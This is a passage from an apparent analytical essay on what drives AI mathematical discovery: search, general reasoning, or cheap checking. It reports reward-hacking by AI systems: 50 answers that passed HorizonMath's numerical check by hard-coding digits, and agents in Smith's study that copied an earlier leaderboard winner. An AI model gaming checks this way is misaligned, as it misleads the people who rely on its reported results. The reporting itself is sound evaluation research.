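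The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The old construction treats grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1, and certain distances occur often because of how these numbers factorise. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. It showed that the systems it needed exist by using infinite class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory. Number theorists knew this tool well, but its link to plane geometry surprised them.

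It is hard to see how an AlphaEvolve-style search could have found this. The obvious scoring program would count unit distances in finite sets of points. For any set a computer could store, C/log log n is much larger than 0.014, so Erdős's grid would probably have kept scoring highest. The result required an argument about infinitely many n at once.

Sceptics accept the result but describe it differently. In Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that the model patiently explored known techniques along paths that people find too tiring. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, credits "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of technical tools. He adds that most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it, so they had tried to prove it rather than disprove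 it. On this account, the model did search, but inside its own chain of reasoning and without a harness directing it, which Newport considers the real technical news.

Persisting with a problem takes more compute. OpenAI measured afterwards how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, so it evidently thinks success depends partly on compute. It had also tried the model on a whole collection of Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof", meaning that they establish that AI can make major contributions to mathematics, but not how often it will.

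### Ten results for about $2,000

The evidence broadened considerably on 1 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of Astra. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the company released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. The results include tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a hardness result for a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography, and the first proof that non-sofic groups exist. A group is an algebraic object that describes symmetries, and it is sofic if finite groups can approximate it in a particular way.

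OpenAI's page gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", so the figure covers all ten results, or about $200 each on average. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives $2,000 as the total. In a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took the cost to be under $2,000 for each result. OpenAI changed some of its wording after publication, and Willison may have read an earlier version.

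The $2,000 covers only tokens, priced at the public rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It excludes the work of turning the arguments into manuscripts and Lean proofs, and apparently also the cost of attempts on problems that Astra failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a post in which Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, and that it had not spent much on each.

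Even with those gaps, the price counts against the view that discoveries need huge spending on each problem. A general model solved ten hard problems for roughly the price of a good laptop, whereas OpenAI's executives estimated that the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars. In May, ten weeks before the ten solutions, Newport had guessed that the unit-distance model was "massively expensive to prompt", and expected smaller models tuned for mathematics, with more elaborate harnesses, to prevail.

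One of the ten also gives a rough comparison between models. In a two-player quantum game, the players share quantum particles but can't talk to each other. If they play many copies at once, their chance of winning all of them should fall quickly as the number of copies grows. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years on this question in graduate school. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls polynomially, and Astra has now proved that it falls exponentially. According to the longer text that Mowshowitz quotes, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it made little progress. Nobody matched the two models' budgets, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if better models matter more than more attempts.

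In a second comparison, Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. He had solutions to five within 24 hours. The two models found essentially the same argument on only one problem, Ehrhart's volume conjecture.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained that OpenAI had not run a control group. Elliot Glazer suspected that Astra was no great leap over Sol and that OpenAI had simply made a concerted effort to get results out of it. Both points weaken the claim that Astra is special. They weaken the view that general reasoning drives progress much less, since two companies' general models solved the same open problems, mostly by different approaches, with no search system built for any of them.

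Alpöge had an advantage over OpenAI because he already knew the problems were solvable. OpenAI had separated them from the ones on which Astra made no progress. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how Fable would have done on OpenAI's original list.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and the partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's timeline starts from. Another manuscript lowers the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω from about 2.37 to 2.25, whereas AlphaEvolve's search for better bounds on ω worked on the later decimal places of the old record.

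OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. The step towards the Riemann hypothesis was an exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from the prompt: "Even if the problem is 'open,' the intention is that you should resolve it".

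Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) identifies the model behind the October results as the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. That proof took thousands of agents several days. Most of the October results needed far fewer agents and far less time, so the same model could make discoveries at very different scales.

The 372 figure is a count of families and the 4,000 figure is a count of problems, so dividing them doesn't show that the model solves 9% of the open problems it sees. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so one family may answer several of the problems OpenAI posed. Some families also make progress on a problem without settling it.

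Selection affects the numerator too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may have solved other problems that the company considered too minor, which would make the true rate higher.

Errors lower the share of problems solved. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used, and it revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. At release, 127 of the solved problems had one, or about 3% of the 4,000, which is a reasonable floor for the share solved. By late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's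 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, though some errors may be serious.

Any percentage also depends on what was in the 4,000, and OpenAI has not released the list. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant. A rate from a list that mixes famous conjectures with questions nobody had asked is hard to apply to any other list.

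The October release was also, in a sense, a large-scale search. OpenAI posed thousands of problems and kept the ones the model solved, which is generate-and-filter applied to problems instead of candidate answers. That explains how the company got so many results, but not how the model solved any one of them. A model with almost no chance of proving a hard conjecture in three hours would fail on nearly all of 4,000 such conjectures.

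### Compute out of sight

We can't tell from "three hours of ChatGPT Pro" how the model used that compute. OpenAI (2025) described o3-pro, one of its early Pro models, as a version of o3 "designed to think longer". A company can make a model think longer by extending one chain of reasoning, or by running several chains in parallel and picking or merging the best. Google has said that Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel. If Pro does the same, one prompt may start a small search that the user never sees.

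OpenAI says a single agent, given a single prompt, produced nearly every paper. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. His caution is reasonable, since OpenAI also has not published the compute used for each problem.

Even if the objection is right and Pro runs a few dozen chains, its search would still be tiny next to FunSearch's or AlphaEvolve's. As far as OpenAI has described the procedure, it also lacked the usual outside program to score arguments along the way, so the model had to work out for itself which ones held up. Mowshowitz notes that much of the effort in the published reasoning goes into verification. Telling a sound argument from a flawed one when nobody has written a checker for the problem is a large part of what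 people mean by general reasoning.

A different objection is that the $2,000 covers only the use of Astra, not its training. Mowshowitz says a fair price would include some of the cost of developing it. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of generate-and-filter, because it samples solutions to practice problems and reinforces those that pass a check. Proponents of search can therefore argue that the search happened during training, before anyone asked the question.

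The two kinds of search differ, though, in how reusable their results are. FunSearch's million samples produced a rule for building cap sets, and a new problem needs a new run. Training produces a model that can be used on every later problem, so the training cost per discovery depends on how widely people use the model. For example, a hypothetical training cost of $100 million comes to $10 million per result if divided among ten results, and $10,000 if divided among ten thousand. OpenAI also sells the same model for office work and programming, so any division of the cost is arbitrary.

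The objection matters for forecasting. If general reasoning comes from training at enormous scale, progress still depends on spending, and a laboratory that can't afford the training can't get the ability by writing a better prompt.

### Borrowed ideas

Within days of the August release, mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from the literature without citing them properly. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. Miller called the omission a sign of research misconduct. The key step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

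OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later changed that wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks the company's mathematicians did their best to credit others in the paper, and blames the company's publicity. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took responsibility for the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. In October 2025, critics had already accused the company of overstating GPT-5's role in work on Erdős problems.

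Whether OpenAI behaved badly is a separate question from whether its model can reason. The borrowing fits the reasoning view fairly well, since using a known technique in a new place is one of the habits that training is supposed to teach. No person had completed the proof from the 2019 paper in the seven years since it was published. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote that paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

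The borrowing does undermine the idea that the model succeeded where human work had stalled. In both cases people had recently found important pieces, much as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had for Navier–Stokes. The results are therefore better evidence that models can combine published ideas than that they can produce new ones. The unit-distance proof also used established tools, but it applied them in a field where hardly anyone expected them to matter, so it is the stronger example of the two.

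The October manuscripts seem better in this respect, though not uniformly. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop".

A further worry, which citations can't settle, is that a model may have drawn on unpublished work. Buckmaster says in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* that it is still unclear whether mathematicians who use these models have unknowingly given them information that helped the models finish first. OpenAI denies having seen his drafts on Navier–Stokes but can't rule out this indirect route. If a model had trained on someone's unfinished draft, its proof would no longer be an example of solving a problem that nobody had prepared it for.

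## The case that cheap checking and problem framing matter more than either

FunSearch kept only the programs that passed its checker, and reasoning models learn from solutions that a checker has marked. Because both rely on a checker, people who hold this view expect AI to advance fastest where answers are easy to check and someone has already put the problem in a checkable form, whether the system searches, reasons or does both.

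Proponents of this view argue that search and reinforcement learning both depend on a checker. A search that generates a million candidates is useless unless something can discard nearly all of them, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every solution. They conclude that a field without a checker can't make progress by either method.

The last step is weak because the checker that filters search results can differ from the one that marks answers in training. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that come with their own check, such as a program with a set of tests, from tasks where only related problems have known answers, such as competition problems with an answer key. Search on an open problem needs a checker for that problem, but training needs only checkable practice problems, and the trained model can then work on questions that have no checker. For example,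 no program scored OpenAI's model while it worked on the unit-distance conjecture.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the best-known version of this argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check. People agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Circle packing has all five. Lean proofs lack the ranking, since Lean rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense. Wei points out that trainers can still get a graded score by averaging pass or fail results over many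 problems, but this doesn't help someone searching for a proof of one particular theorem.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests does the same for a program. The AlphaEvolve users who spent months refining their scoring rules were doing this.

As evidence, Wei observes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the record has few cases that could count against his law. The law also covers only solvable tasks, so whenever AI fails at something easy to check, a defender can say the task was impossible. A better test would use easily checked problems chosen without regard to whether AI could already solve them.

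### Hard to find, easy to check

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. To check a grid with 668 rows, a computer compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications, or roughly a second on a laptop. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid. Researchers call this difference between the effort of finding an answer and checking it a generator–verifier gap.

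A simple formula shows why the gap matters. If it costs g to produce a candidate and c to check it, and each candidate is right with probability p, the average cost of a correct answer is

(g + c) / p.

Suppose a candidate costs one cent, a check costs a tenth of a cent, and one candidate in 100,000 is right. A correct answer then costs $1,100. If each check is instead a $1,000 laboratory test, a correct answer costs about $100 million, and making the candidates free would hardly change that. A better model whose candidates were right a thousand times as often would cut the laboratory cost to about $100,000. Expensive checking is therefore a reason to want better reasoning as well as to expect little from large-scale search.

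Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built a benchmark called HorizonMath from problems with this gap. Ten of its 113 problems have known solutions and are used for calibration, and the rest are unsolved. Some require an object that nobody has found, and some require an improvement on a published record. Most require an exact formula for a number that people can only compute approximately.

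One problem of this last type concerns an integral from physics, worth about 1.77425. The prompt gives only the first few digits, so that a model can't simply tune a formula until it fits. The checker computes the model's formula and compares it with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. GPT-5.4 Pro answered

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This agreed with the reference to 140 digits.

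The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems. It solved seven of the ten calibration problems, which people had already solved, and six of the 103 open ones. Wang and colleagues generally gave each model one attempt per problem, and more attempts might have raised the score. Most of the problems remained unsolved even though every one has a quick check.

The comparison between models fits the third view less well. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the open problems, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved those and three more. Six models from other companies solved none. All the models had the same problems and checkers, so the differences came from the models and, in one case, from the coding harness around the model.

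FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows the same thing over time. According to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI added the 668-row Hadamard matrix in February 2026. In August it provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. A solution would have been just as quick to check in February. Quick checking made the problem a good target, but something else had to improve before anyone could solve it.

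### Who writes the checkers

The benchmarks better support the other half of the third view, that people do much of the work before a model starts. According to the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, a mathematician who contributes an open problem to FrontierMath must also supply an account of its history and significance, a program that evaluates solutions (with documentation and test cases), and the exact prompt for the AI. Epoch AI says that paying mathematicians for this is its main cost. It also requires that a problem have resisted serious attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first of these problems that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Brian had since tried several times to settle it and failed.

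Even this much care doesn't guarantee a working checker. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers would have missed too many correct solutions. One was to find a surface with many singularities, or sharp points, and the other was to find an algorithm that recognises a certain class of knots. In September it removed a third, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for its program to check.

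HorizonMath's checkers had the opposite problem and accepted invalid answers. A model can match a number to 20 digits without finding a formula, by writing the digits into its code or integrating numerically. So Wang and colleagues had a language model inspect each answer for forbidden operations. It rejected 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex that had passed the numerical check. Sol solved ten problems legitimately, so the numerical check alone would have credited it with about 60.

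A quick check may also work for only one possible answer to a question. A program that checks whether an object has the right properties can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of its open problems have no solution that its checkers could accept.

The benchmarks also leave out most of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that the "vast majority" of open problems require a proof of a general statement and have no object to check, though they give no count. Bloom is on the editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, so he is partly criticizing his own project. *OEIS Open* (2026) makes the same criticism. Both papers replace custom checkers with Lean, which can check a proof or disproof of a conjecture. Epoch AI had avoided Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical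 ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs.

Framing can also continue after work begins. Another FrontierMath problem asked for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃, which has about ten million elements. People and AI solved it together in August. One of the solvers wrote that some of the most important decisions were clearly mathematical judgements by the human collaborators, and another said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human, and a month later created a "human + AI" label for such cases.

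### What hypotheses add for an agent

If checking and framing matter most, changing the method while keeping the checker fixed should make little difference. Smith (2026) tested this unusually thoroughly in *The Little Scientist*. The task was to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins bind to when they switch genes on or off. An agent running on the language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find the motif in a set of DNA sequences. Smith scored each program by the probability that its motif ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy, so guessing scores 0.5.

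In each round, the agent had to write down a hypothesis, predict its score, change the program, run the test and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When the agent stopped improving, a second agent suggested a new way to frame the problem. The best program scored 0.842 across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool for the job.

Smith then tested which of these steps had helped. In a preregistered experiment, he compared ten versions of the loop, with ten runs of each and 15 scored attempts per run. Most versions removed one or more parts of the procedure. The simplest gave the model only the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and its own last attempt. He also compared the loop with plain sampling, drawing about 200 programs independently from the same model and calculating how good the best of 15 would be on average.

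| Method | Average score on the quick test | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 111 million |
| Best of 15 independent programs | about 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Barest loop | 0.890 | not comparable |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat plain sampling from the no-procedure prompt, and the full procedure did clearly worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The agent also predicted scores poorly. Depending on the version, 32% to 61% of actual scores fell within the predicted range. Most misses happened because the agent was too optimistic, and its predictions didn't improve with practice.

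The quick test used only 15 datasets, so Smith also scored programs on 53 datasets that the agents had not been optimising for. The best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best from the simplest loop 0.874 and the best independent draw 0.876. Evolutionary systems scored about the same, with one program at 0.882. These are the best of many programs, picked after the fact, so their order means little. But the scores are close together even though the methods differ greatly, which is what the third view predicts.

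Smith's conclusion is closer to the search view. He thinks automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model already learned in training. His evidence comes from one fairly weak model on one task with an automatic score, which is too little to support a claim about AI agents in general. His view also doesn't explain the unit-distance proof, where the model had no score to select on.

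Smith's results on the checker itself are more useful. His first search ran for 13 days, used 98 million tokens and stalled. The synthetic data in his test didn't track real performance well, and a script was deleting the detailed results before the agent could read them. He switched to real data, restored the reports and rewrote the prompt. A second search, with the same model and almost exactly the same number of tokens, found the program that beat STREME. Because he changed several things at once, it's unclear how much the better test contributed.

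The quick test also became a poor guide once programs scored very highly on it. In one run, the quick score kept rising while the score on the 53 datasets rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Other programs with nearly perfect quick scores got about 0.6 on real data or found no motifs at all. Separately, two agents read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier winner, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

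### Slow checks and matters of judgement

Smith's agents could test a program without a laboratory, but most scientific ideas are harder to test. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to evaluate. In medicine, an easier test often stands in for the real one. Smith describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse in which agents search the literature and analyse data from laboratory experiments, and credits it with the first drug candidate from AI agents to be validated in cell culture. That is a real experimental check, but cultured cells are only a stand-in for patients, as the quick test was for the 53 datasets. Smith expects repeated cycles of hypothesis and test to help more when the feedback comes from real experiments, but his own study had no laboratory work and so didn't test this.

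Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back. They accept it, then ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. They want to lower c in the formula above. This is a practical consequence of the third view, and a rather different priority from building a larger model or running more agents.

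They also see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their evidence includes an early experiment in which frontier agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This suggests that success on Erdős problems won't carry over quickly to research in general.

However, the rejections don't show that checkability explains the gap. Writing a research paper is also longer and messier work than proving a stated theorem, and the agent has to choose the question itself. A supporter of the reasoning view could say that open-ended research is harder and that better models will eventually manage it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty, some with a checker and some without, and see whether the gap remains.

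### Models that write their own checks

People who credit general reasoning can reply more strongly that models increasingly build the checkers themselves. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, wrote the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Adamczewski and Bloom used an automated pipeline to write Lean statements for 17 Erdős problems that nobody had formalised, and Bloom reviewed each one. *rethinking verifiability* suggests that agents could also create checks for parts of a problem as they work. If so, checkers would be partly a product of general reasoning, and the third view would be much less independent of the second.

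People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, stress that a translation can compile, and even have a proof, yet change the original meaning. Part of Erdős problem 741, for example, uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that a proof agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading is still open. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but someone still had to decide which reading Erdős intended.

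Choosing problems is also still largely a human job. *OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures that a model translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom call the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain. Bloom picked problems for their own benchmark by hand, and he describes the choice as personal and subjective.

### Learned judges

Supporters of large-scale search can reply that the filter need not be a strict program. A language model can act as the judge, which would open up fields where nobody can write a checker. How well this works depends on the judge's mistakes. Suppose a share p of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts all of those but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

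p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If one candidate in 100,000 is right and the judge accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000, only about 1% of the accepted answers are right. A longer search produces more accepted answers, but still only about 1% of them are right. If a better model gets one candidate in 100 right, about 91% of the answers the same judge accepts are right. A fallible judge is therefore much more useful with a strong reasoner than with a system that relies on many poor guesses.

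The judge's task matters as well. HorizonMath's language model only had to decide whether a short piece of code used a forbidden operation, and it worked alongside a numerical check. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which writes whole research papers, uses a language model as the reviewer that decides whether a paper passes. Smith objects that such a reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the paper. It would then miss the kinds of errors the writer tends to make, and the formula, which treats all wrong answers alike, would be too optimistic.

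A flawed filter can select bad programs even when the model gets no feedback. Smith drew programs independently, then simulated picking the one with the highest score on a quick test from larger and larger groups of draws. With one of his two prompts, larger groups gave better programs on the 53 datasets, up to a limit. With the other, the draws included a program that did very well on the quick test but badly on real data, and he picked it more often as the groups grew.

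## Does evolutionary search beat plain sampling from the same model?

An evolutionary system involves many choices that plain sampling avoids, such as which earlier programs to show the model, how many separate populations to keep and when to abandon a line of work. If those choices add little once the model and the budget are fixed, the credit for a discovery belongs to the model, the number of samples or whoever framed the problem. Most versions of Smith's motif-finding agent failed to beat plain sampling, but that test covered only one task and one fairly weak model. Other groups ran wider tests in 2026.

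### Nine bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with the two simple baselines from their circle-packing experiment on nine of the mathematical problems on which Google DeepMind had tried AlphaEvolve. One baseline was plain sampling. The other sampled in batches, and for each batch the model saw a few earlier programs picked at random. The researchers spent $20 per problem on each method, and all three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same bare description of each problem.

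| Problem | Better | Plain sampling | Batches that see earlier programs | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
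| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

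Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The batches won four, tied two and lost three. So plain sampling came close to ShinkaEvolve but was not better overall. The batches did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that seeing earlier programs helps and that choosing them by score adds little.

The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the full comparison already cost more than $70 a problem, so one lucky or unlucky run could change a row. They do seem to have given it a fair chance, since they adjusted some of its settings after it did badly on the defaults, and Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs.

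The clearest counterexample is the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every $20 method finished more than 150 spheres short of the human record from before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write down a construction directly and, at least at first, don't extend the known ones. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Its result of 593 spheres shows that $20 of sampling can fall far short, but it is weak evidence for evolutionary search, since ShinkaEvolve also evolves its programs and came last.

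The same team also tested ten contest problems that ask for fast approximate solutions. Each method wrote 50 programs, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems. Plain sampling did worse on ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. It matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two, while the batches matched or beat it on six. Feedback from running the code mattered in these competitions, because first drafts almost never ran without errors and the researchers had to let both baselines debug their programs.

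### Hints and formulations

The expert prompt that made ShinkaEvolve more reliable at circle packing made both baselines worse when Gideoni and colleagues tried it on them. Plain sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and the batches from 2.636 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. Plain sampling did find ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 samples when it was given an improved prompt that included an exact routine for computing the best radii.

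Changing the mathematical formulation had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of A(f) and the same quantity for the transform can't fall below some constant. Nobody knows the constant, but any function with a small product gives an upper bound on it. Earlier work, including AlphaEvolve's, searched only among functions of the form

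f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) · e^(−πx²),

where the H's are fixed polynomials in x and the α's are numbers to choose. Functions of this form are their own Fourier transforms, so there is only one function to adjust.

With this formulation, all the methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed four more terms and rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors. For the same $20, plain sampling, the batches and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

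They also tested the reverse by shrinking the space of possible answers. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed the square to 2.514. When the functions in Erdős's overlap problem could have only ten steps, all three got 0.3824. On problems like these, the formulation limits how good an answer can be, and almost any reasonable method reaches that limit. This can't fully explain the kissing number results, where all three stopped far below a known answer.

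### Paying by the token

Researchers usually compare evolutionary search and plain sampling at an equal number of candidate programs, called proposals. But an evolutionary proposal uses more input tokens, because its prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. A plain sample needs only the task description.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search with independent sampling from the same model, GPT-5 mini. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolved proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of proposals and samples therefore gives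 evolution about six times the compute.

The tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and three computing problems. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The computing problems are assigning requests to servers that run language models (PRISM), planning cheap ways to copy data between cloud locations (Cloudcast), and scheduling database transactions.

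The table gives the best evolutionary score divided by the best plain-sampling score, with the range across the three systems. A value of 1.00 means a tie.

| Task | Equal proposals, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, GPT-5 mini | Equal tokens, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
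| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolutionary search beat plain sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The other three were all on Heilbronn, where it won by 23% to 28%.

Changing the unit lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite the sixfold price difference, because plain sampling gained little from its extra attempts. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing, about 0.4% on PRISM and on transaction scheduling, 1.4% on Heilbronn and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

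The comparison budget also favours sampling. Oved and colleagues had only 8,000 samples per task, so they stopped each comparison at the number of tokens those samples used, between 28 and 48 million. The 40 evolutionary runs of one system on one task used between 108 and 309 million. When the comparison stops, sampling has nearly levelled off but evolution is still improving, so a larger budget would probably widen evolution's lead. For this reason, they call their margins lower bounds.

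A margin of a few percent can also matter a great deal in discovery. In circle packing, researchers compete over the fourth decimal place, so a method that stops at about 2.53, 4% below the record of 2.636, has found nothing new.

The last column of the table is the main reason not to generalise from the first result. Like GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained a lot from evolution on Heilbronn and a little on circles. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a different pattern, with evolution beating sampling by 30% on average across the three computing tasks, including Cloudcast, where GPT-5 mini had shown almost no difference. How much evolution helps therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

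The answer also depends on how a system divides its budget between separate runs and longer runs. A companion study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that the best division changed with the system, the task and the total budget. On PRISM with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last of the three systems when each had one run and first when each had 40. This reversal is another reason to be cautious about the single ShinkaEvolve runs in the $20 comparison.

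### The schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

Before the researchers audited the results, the largest advantage in the token study was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as much as plain sampling. A program's score on this task is

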